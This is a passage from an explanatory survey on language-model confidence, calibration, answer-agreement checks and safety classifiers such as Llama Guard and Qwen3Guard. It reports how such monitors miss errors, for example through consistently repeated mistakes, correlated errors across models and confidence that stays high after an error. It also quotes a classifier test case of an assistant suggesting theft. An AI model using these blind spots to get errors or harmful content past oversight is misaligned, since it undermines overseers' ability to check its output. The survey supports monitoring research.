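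A model can also judge an answer after writing it. In an influential version of this method, introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. This works however the answer is worded, but it requires another call to the model and access to at least one token probability. The model also has the same gaps in knowledge when it judges the answer as when it wrote it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) names a further bias in its title.

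The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage in its reply, which works with any API. However, the model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of the reply. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that the percentage may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's habits in following instructions. Most of the recent figures below are for confidence stated in the reply, because newer commercial models rarely return token probabilities.

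### How training changes calibration

Training on raw text tends to produce good calibration because a model minimizes its loss by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the text. If a sentence continues with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, the model's average loss (the negative log-probability of the actual continuation) is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this argument. If a model put too much probability on the texts it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should remove the excess.

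Later training often has a different goal. Suppose A is the right answer 60% of the time, B is right otherwise, and the model earns one point for each right answer. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. Its probability for A rises to 1 while its accuracy stays at 60%. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model, so the effect is weaker in practice.

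Evidence of the effect goes back to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* narrowed down the cause by comparing three related 7-billion-parameter models. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. Imitation training uses the same log-probability loss as the original training, but preference training doesn't. Having the model reason step by step before answering could also break calibration.

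A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. If it is unsure about a birthday, it may spread its probability over many dates, but the software still picks one. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained on raw text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer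 errors because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, one point for a right one and none for declining, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is three points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two models.

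This is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they overstate their confidence. A model could guess on every question and still report 20% confidence in its weakest answers without losing points. Reported confidence doesn't affect the score on ordinary accuracy tests, so developers who tune a model to such tests have no reason to correct inaccurate confidence figures.

### Figures for recent models

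ConfidenceBench contains 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing. A guesser who always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367, and four others also scored worse than the guesser.

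The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so comparing models by it requires some care. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every question. Its actual score was better, which shows that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. Stating 70.5% for every question would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than the near-tie in scores suggests.

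*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on proof tasks. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.008, while Gemini 3.1's still differed by 0.12. This difference matters to anyone who plans to trust a model's most confident answers.

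Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested somewhat newer models as financial analysts. Each model answered 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a full folder that also held irrelevant ones. The table shows the results of applying a simple monitor that raises an alarm whenever stated confidence is below 90%. It excludes four answers from Claude Fable 5 that lacked a usable confidence figure.

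| Model and documents | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0 of 21 | 0 of 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 4 of 26 | 1 of 97 |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant only | 91.8% | 89.4% | 8 of 13 | 18 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% | 14 of 23 | 23 of 95 |

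With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the model that gives every answer 65% confidence, except that its confidence was also too high. Fable 5's confidence was more useful. With the full folder, the monitor would have caught 61% of Fable 5's wrong answers, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. That might be good enough for deciding which answers a person should check, but the false-alarm rate would be too high for blocking answers automatically. The measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers that gave a date or an amount in an unexpected form.

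### Confidence in the middle of the reasoning

All of these figures describe a model's confidence either before it starts a problem or after it has answered, and the right confidence can differ between the two. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 60%. Once it has written a solution, its confidence should move towards 100% or zero, depending on whether that solution is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give both numbers. The target before reasoning is the success rate over several attempts, and the target afterwards is whether the actual answer is correct.

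For stated confidence to give early warning, a model's confidence that its work so far is correct would have to start falling while it is still reasoning. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether this happens in four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters as they solved school and competition mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the models stated their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions but not the confidence figures, then located the first wrong step in each solution. The analysis covered 2,017 solutions with errors, all on problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

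Confidence barely changed when a model made its first error. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. It fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, this confidence separated sound reasoning from reasoning that had gone wrong with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561. When steps at different positions were compared, the step number alone reached 0.692 to 0.739, because errors accumulate as a solution goes on.

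The models also failed to combine their confidence in individual steps, giving nearly the same number for the whole solution as for the latest step. If five steps each have a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, there is only a 77% chance that all five are right.

Theron then cut solutions off just after the wrong step, replaced the confidence figures with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The continuations reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with 10% than with 95%. In another version, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work whenever its overall confidence was below 50%. The table shows the share of right answers in that version, including a control in which the figures followed a correct step.

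| Model | After a wrong step: 95% → 10% | After a sound step: 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

So these models could fix some errors when something else signalled doubt, but they also abandoned sound work. The last column shows the precision an outside monitor needs for inserted doubt to help more than it hurts. If doubt adds g points after wrong steps and removes d points after sound ones, the precision must exceed d/(g + d). For Llama that is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 58.9%. A monitor with 8% precision, like the one in the opening section's example, would make all four models worse.

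Even a successful repair comes after the problem starts, because the inserted figure follows the wrong step. The study also doesn't establish why the confidence stayed so high. The models may not have detected the errors, or their token probabilities may have reflected the errors while the percentages they gave did not. Theron didn't compare the token probabilities. None of the four models was large or trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for current commercial models.

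Confidence is harder to measure in models that reason at length, because their traces don't divide neatly into steps. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends sampling several 200-token continuations from the same point and checking whether the next piece of reasoning stays the same. This method needs only text, but it takes extra computation at every point it checks.

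### Estimating reliability from an unfinished trace

If a model's own running confidence is uninformative, a separate program can estimate the chance of success from the reasoning trace so far. Song, Li and Liu (2026) do this with Bayes' rule in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. Their tracker assumes that the reasoning is in either a reliable or an unreliable state and may switch between the two. It learns from earlier traces with known outcomes how common each kind of signal is in each state. The signals include numerical scores, phrases in which the model checks or corrects itself, and, in some versions, readings of the model's activations.

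In a simplified example without switching between states, the tracker starts with a 60% probability that the reasoning is reliable, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The next phrase is twice as common in the unreliable state as in the reliable one, so the odds halve to 0.75 to 1 and the probability falls to 43%.

The hardest MATH-500 problems in the study show how slowly evidence can build up. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model got 71% of its attempts wrong. The AUROC of a tracker that combined two kinds of signal depended on how much of the trace it had seen:

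| Share of the trace seen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.586 |
| 75% | 0.733 |
| 100% | 0.786 |

After 5% of the trace, the tracker had no information that could separate good attempts from bad ones, so the best calibrated estimate was the base rate, a 29% chance of success for every attempt. An alarm based on that estimate would flag all attempts or none. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that the information in token confidence was concentrated towards the end of the reasoning.

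More accurate probabilities did not always bring better ranking. On AIME 2025, a tracker that used only a numerical score improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a running average of that score, but its AUROC was 0.107 lower than that of the best of the simple baselines, which included one based on length. Text features helped more on the hardest MATH-500 problems, where they raised the AUROC by 0.110 over the best simple baseline. On RIMO-N, a set of olympiad problems, stopping a trace at the first alarm would have saved about half the computation spent on wrong attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 45% to 51%.

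In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the state of the reasoning and gives more weight to those that predict the next observation well. The possible states are normal progress, insight and backtracking. The observations are grades for each step from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge reasoning. On school arithmetic problems, the filter had an AUROC of 0.850, about the same as strong alternatives. It was better calibrated than two simpler methods, with an ECE of 0.111, against 0.305 for the average of the step grades and 0.311 for a running average.

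On average, the filter's verdict came with 12% of the steps remaining, or three steps before the end of a 25-step solution, with no loss of accuracy. This saves some computation, but the first error may occur well before the verdict. Song and colleagues also check their estimates against final answers, so neither study shows a warning before the first error.

### When the questions change

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so it can fail when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on two kinds of tax question that it doesn't distinguish. It gets 95% of ordinary cases right but only 45% of cases that fall under a recent exception. If nine questions in ten are ordinary, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, and it is perfectly calibrated. If a change in the law then brings half the questions under the exception, accuracy falls to 70%, while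 the model, which hasn't changed, still states 90%. A correction that the operator fitted to last year's questions wouldn't fix this, because the model was already calibrated on those questions.

Something similar may explain why the best models on ConfidenceBench look so poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam computes calibration error from the confidence that models state. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%, about what it would have scored by stating 96% confidence in every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4%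 and an error of 46%, although it had been slightly too cautious on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench.

The two tests differ in format and scoring as well as difficulty, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, a single calibration figure for a model is of little use in judging how far to trust it on other work. An operator has to measure calibration on a recent sample of real questions with checked answers, and repeat this when the questions change. Any alarm threshold fitted to past answers needs the same checks, including the thresholds with a guaranteed error rate explained in "Measuring whether an alarm comes early enough".

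## Checking whether repeated answers agree

A customer who sees only a model's text output can still ask it the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. Researchers first used this idea to improve answers and later to check them.

### Taking a vote

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 separate solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to reach the same answer by different routes, and incorrect ones to tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

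Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question and picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 15 samples is then right 79% of the time. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered two small models' expected accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Neither agreement among a few samples nor token entropy could identify those questions in advance.

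Voting can fix little on easy questions because models already answer most of them correctly. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had a second model pick the most consistent answer from up to 20 solutions by Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, but used about 20 times the tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with about 15 times the tokens. Loo considers this wasteful, but the gain on MATH-500 removed four fifths of the remaining errors, which could be worth the extra tokens where mistakes have serious consequences.

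A monitor can also use the size of the majority as its score. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM-era models were more accurate on problems where more of their solutions agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on newer models with up to 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. An alarm for agreement below 80% would have caught only about 29% of the wrong answers and flagged about 17% of the correct ones.

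A smaller test on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, gave a similar detection rate but fewer false alarms. The same rule would have flagged about 5 of Opus's 20 wrong answers and 1 of its 28 right ones. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, and agreement among its samples was a better sign that an answer was right. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Sonnet's answer was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus.

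Some of the agreement in these tests came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every ordering on only 35% of questions. The model seems to have chosen answers partly by their position. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

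### Testing each sentence against other samples

A vote needs a short final answer that software can count. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to whole passages. The method generates 20 more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original response with each new response. In the most accurate version, a language model answers whether each new response supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average.

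One sentence in the loan example from the opening section incorrectly gave the interest as €3,000. If 14 of 20 new responses didn't support that figure, the sentence would score 0.7. Scoring each sentence could show the operator which one to check, whereas a score for the whole response could not.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows the PR-AUC for two tasks. The second is harder because it counts only major errors and leaves out passages that GPT-3 invented entirely.

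| Score | Any false sentence | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.832 | 0.389 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model as judge | 0.934 | 0.532 |
| Same judge with a reference text instead of samples | 0.936 | 0.653 |

The 0.934 is less impressive given that random guessing scores 0.730, which is so high because most of the sentences were false. In the last row, the judge compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. On the harder task, this worked considerably better than comparing it with more of GPT-3's writing, so operators should probably use a trusted source where one exists.

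The method takes a lot of computation. With eight sentences in an average passage and 20 new responses, the judge has to answer 160 questions per passage. Cutting the number of responses from 20 to 4 reduced the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 0.783 to 0.765. Using a small model trained to recognise contradictions as the judge also took less computation than using a large language model, and it was nearly as good at finding false sentences, with a PR-AUC of 0.925.

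### Grouping answers by meaning

Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", make a model look less consistent than it is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

The method samples several answers to one question, usually ten. A language model then judges whether pairs of answers imply each other in the context of the question. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

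semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. The full version calculates it from the token probabilities of the answers. A simpler version uses the fraction of sampled answers that fall in group c, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well.

Suppose ten answers to the loan question fall into three groups. Seven give the correct total repayment of €11,600, two give €13,000 and one gives €13,382. The semantic entropy is then:

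−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, log 10, or 2.30 nats. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm at 0.80, but the score wouldn't show which group was right. The score would be the same if seven answers were €13,000 and two were €11,600.

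If all ten answers were €13,000, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be −1 × log 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, the same as for ten correct answers, so the monitor would pass the wrong answer as reliable.

An entropy of zero doesn't prove that the model always gives the same answer. If it gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of ten samples will include it.

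The method can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups because the year alone doesn't imply the exact day, and this wrongly raised the entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version of entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its answer was true. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

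Longer passages need an extra step, because two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

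Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

How much this gap matters depends on how often models repeat their mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these repeated mistakes self-consistent errors. To find them, they first recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. If that answer was wrong, they randomly sampled 15 more. They classified the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

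They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. If this continues in larger models, checking whether answers agree will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

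Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors and compared both with the same number of correct answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models and the two sets of questions.

| Detector | What it needs | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
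| Average token log-probability | Log-probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model judges its own answer | Probability of "true" | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Activation probe | Internal activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | Activations of both | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors tend to look slightly more reliable than the correct answers. The other rows are more informative because the definition does not force those detectors to fail. Even the probe, which had access to the model's internal state, did clearly worse on self-consistent errors. The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to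 real use than testing them on questions from the same set.

The share of errors that agreement misses varies greatly between tasks. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all the samples fell into a single group for 39% of hallucinated responses on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy was therefore almost useless for the summaries, although token probabilities often still carried some information.

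### What reasoning does to agreement

Most of those experiments used models that answer directly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested the effect of reasoning on two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. The study calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

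That probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so it wasn't just because reasoning left only the hardest problems unsolved.

This makes a wrong majority more likely on any problem that the model usually gets wrong, but reasoning also leaves fewer such problems. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much overall with reasoning as without it.

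Agreement remained a useful score both with and without reasoning. Outside the benchmark used for fitting, its AUROC was 0.869 without reasoning and 0.805 with it for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.893 and 0.830 for the 32-billion-parameter model. These figures are much better than Ding's results might suggest, partly because they include competition mathematics, where a model can be wrong in many different ways. On questions with four options, wrong answers often coincide by chance, and no score based on a model's output can separate a lucky guess from knowledge. The study estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's correct answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses. At that rate, even a perfect output-based score could reach an AUROC of only 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605.

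Giving confident answers more weight was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. This is compatible with the gains that Fu and colleagues reported for DeepConf, because that method also discards unconfident traces, which the study didn't test.

### Asking a second model

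When one model repeats a mistake, another model may not make it. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with the original one raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

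The second model needs only the text of the answer, so an operator could in principle check a closed model with an open-weight one. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874 on self-consistent errors, while a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825. The operator would still need access to the second model's activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong to train the probe.

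A simpler check is to ask both models the question and raise an alarm if they disagree. This doesn't require access to activations, but it misses errors when both models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. This rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies.

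The 60% and 9.6% figures are compatible because the two studies counted different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those where the other model was right. Free-text answers also allow a wider range of mistakes than multiple-choice questions with three wrong options.

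An agreement check misses more errors when models make the same mistakes. In an invented example, two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 40 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, they agree on about 13 wrong answers, and the check misses about 7% of the first model's errors. If they are instead both wrong on 120 questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, they agree on 72 wrong answers, and the check misses 36%.

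Shared training data may explain why different models make the same errors. If a false claim appears on many websites, models from two companies that trained on those sites may both repeat it, and their agreement is then not independent evidence that the claim is true. Kim and colleagues didn't compare training data, so their results don't establish this cause. Similar methods in later stages of training could also produce shared errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

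Newer comparisons also found many shared errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. About 5 matches would have been expected from each model's habits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could still be chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

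Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to that option.

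### Timing and cost

The main methods above all compare finished answers, so in the loan example they could raise an alarm no earlier than token 400. That is early enough only if the operator holds the response back, and it is too late for both commitment and onset.

Generating the samples in parallel limits the delay, but the operator still has to wait for the slowest sample and then for the comparison. It doesn't reduce the total computation, and with a reasoning model each sample includes its own reasoning. Stopping as soon as the answers agree avoids some of this computation. In Ding's simulation, this cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without increasing the error rate of the majority answer. The savings come from questions on which the samples agree early, including those where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

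A monitor could give earlier results by sampling several continuations of a partial response. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography from the text before it, but rejected this because the new sentences often covered different subjects, such as family in one sample and profession in another. This made the entropy high even if the model could state all the facts correctly. The problem is smaller in mathematics, where every continuation should reach the same final answer. Zhao's test of answer entropy after each reasoning step, described earlier, relied on this. Such methods need an interface that lets the caller supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue, and they require another set of samples at every point they check. "When a model commits to an answer" explains how researchers use resampling to find turning points.

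The earliest warning comes from a version that makes its prediction before the model writes anything. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. To create the training data, they sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the entropy, so they didn't need to mark answers as right or wrong. Once trained, the classifier needs only one pass through the model. It worked almost as well on the last token of the question as near the end of the answer, so an operator could use it to decline a question or look up a source before the model starts to answer.

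The probe is the only method here that could give a warning before a short answer begins, but it needs the model's activations, so a customer of a closed model can't use it. It was also less accurate at detecting wrong answers than the methods that generate ten samples. Because the probe learns to predict semantic entropy, it should miss errors that the model would repeat in every sample. Kossen and colleagues tested it on answers of about 15 to 100 characters, not on long reasoning, where the outcome may depend on steps that the model hasn't yet written.

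## Safety classifiers that read a finished response

Consistency checks can't detect harm, because a model that writes the same burglary instructions ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. To catch harmful content, companies use safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether text breaks a content policy. Many of them judge a response only once it is complete. The model has already written the response by then, but there may still be time to keep it from reaching a reader, or to stop the same user from doing more damage later.

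### From a policy to a score

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early safety classifier built from Meta's Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier receives a policy divided into numbered categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required format of the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier should label the user's message "safe" and the reply "unsafe", under the category of criminal planning.

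The classifier's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as the score, so an operator can choose any threshold. Other moderation tools score each category separately, and Inan and colleagues used the highest of these scores as the overall score.

Llama Guard's training data combined opening messages from an Anthropic dataset with replies written by a Llama model, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose job is to provoke bad behaviour from models, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. The classifier learned to produce these labels from three quarters of the examples and was tested on the rest. About 53% of the responses were unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic, so precision (the share of flagged responses that are actually unsafe) would be much lower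 in real use than in the test. The categories were uneven, with 4,292 responses about criminal planning and only 96 about self-harm.

For some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated categories from the policy and changed the label to "safe". The same reply could therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another. This taught the classifier to apply the policy it was given instead of a general idea of harm.

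### The score depends on the policy

A classifier's measured accuracy is its agreement with labels that people or models assigned under a particular policy. For example, if a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves, Llama Guard's policy treats any reply that doesn't link to health resources as inappropriate, even a supportive one. A company that allows supportive replies without a link would count many of the resulting alarms as false. Changing the threshold wouldn't necessarily help, because the classifier may give such a reply a higher score than one the company prohibits.

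Alibaba's Qwen3Guard makes part of this disagreement visible. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), which used it to test Arabic language models, it labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, names the type of harm, and records whether the model refused. In strict mode, "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. In one comparison in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100.)

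An invented test with 200 responses shows how this can happen:

| Classifier's label | Unsafe under the test's policy | Safe under the test's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 26 | 1 |
| Controversial | 59 | 14 |
| Safe | 15 | 85 |

Strict mode catches 85 of the 100 unsafe responses with 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 85. Loose mode catches only 26, for an F1 of 41. If the test used a more permissive policy that allowed all 59 of the unsafe responses the classifier labelled controversial, strict mode's F1 would fall to 37 and loose mode's would rise to 76, even though the classifier's labels would be the same.

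The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing which one fits the traffic, so those averages probably overstate performance in real use.

Some newer classifiers reason about a policy supplied by the operator before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that interpret a developer's written policy each time they classify a text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this "bring-your-own-policy", in which the developer sets the categories, definitions and thresholds. Llama Guard could already apply an unfamiliar policy, with or without a few examples, so the main addition is the written reasoning, which a moderator can read when a verdict looks odd. That reasoning isn't always reliable. OpenAI's *Performance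 and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the models' safety challenges.

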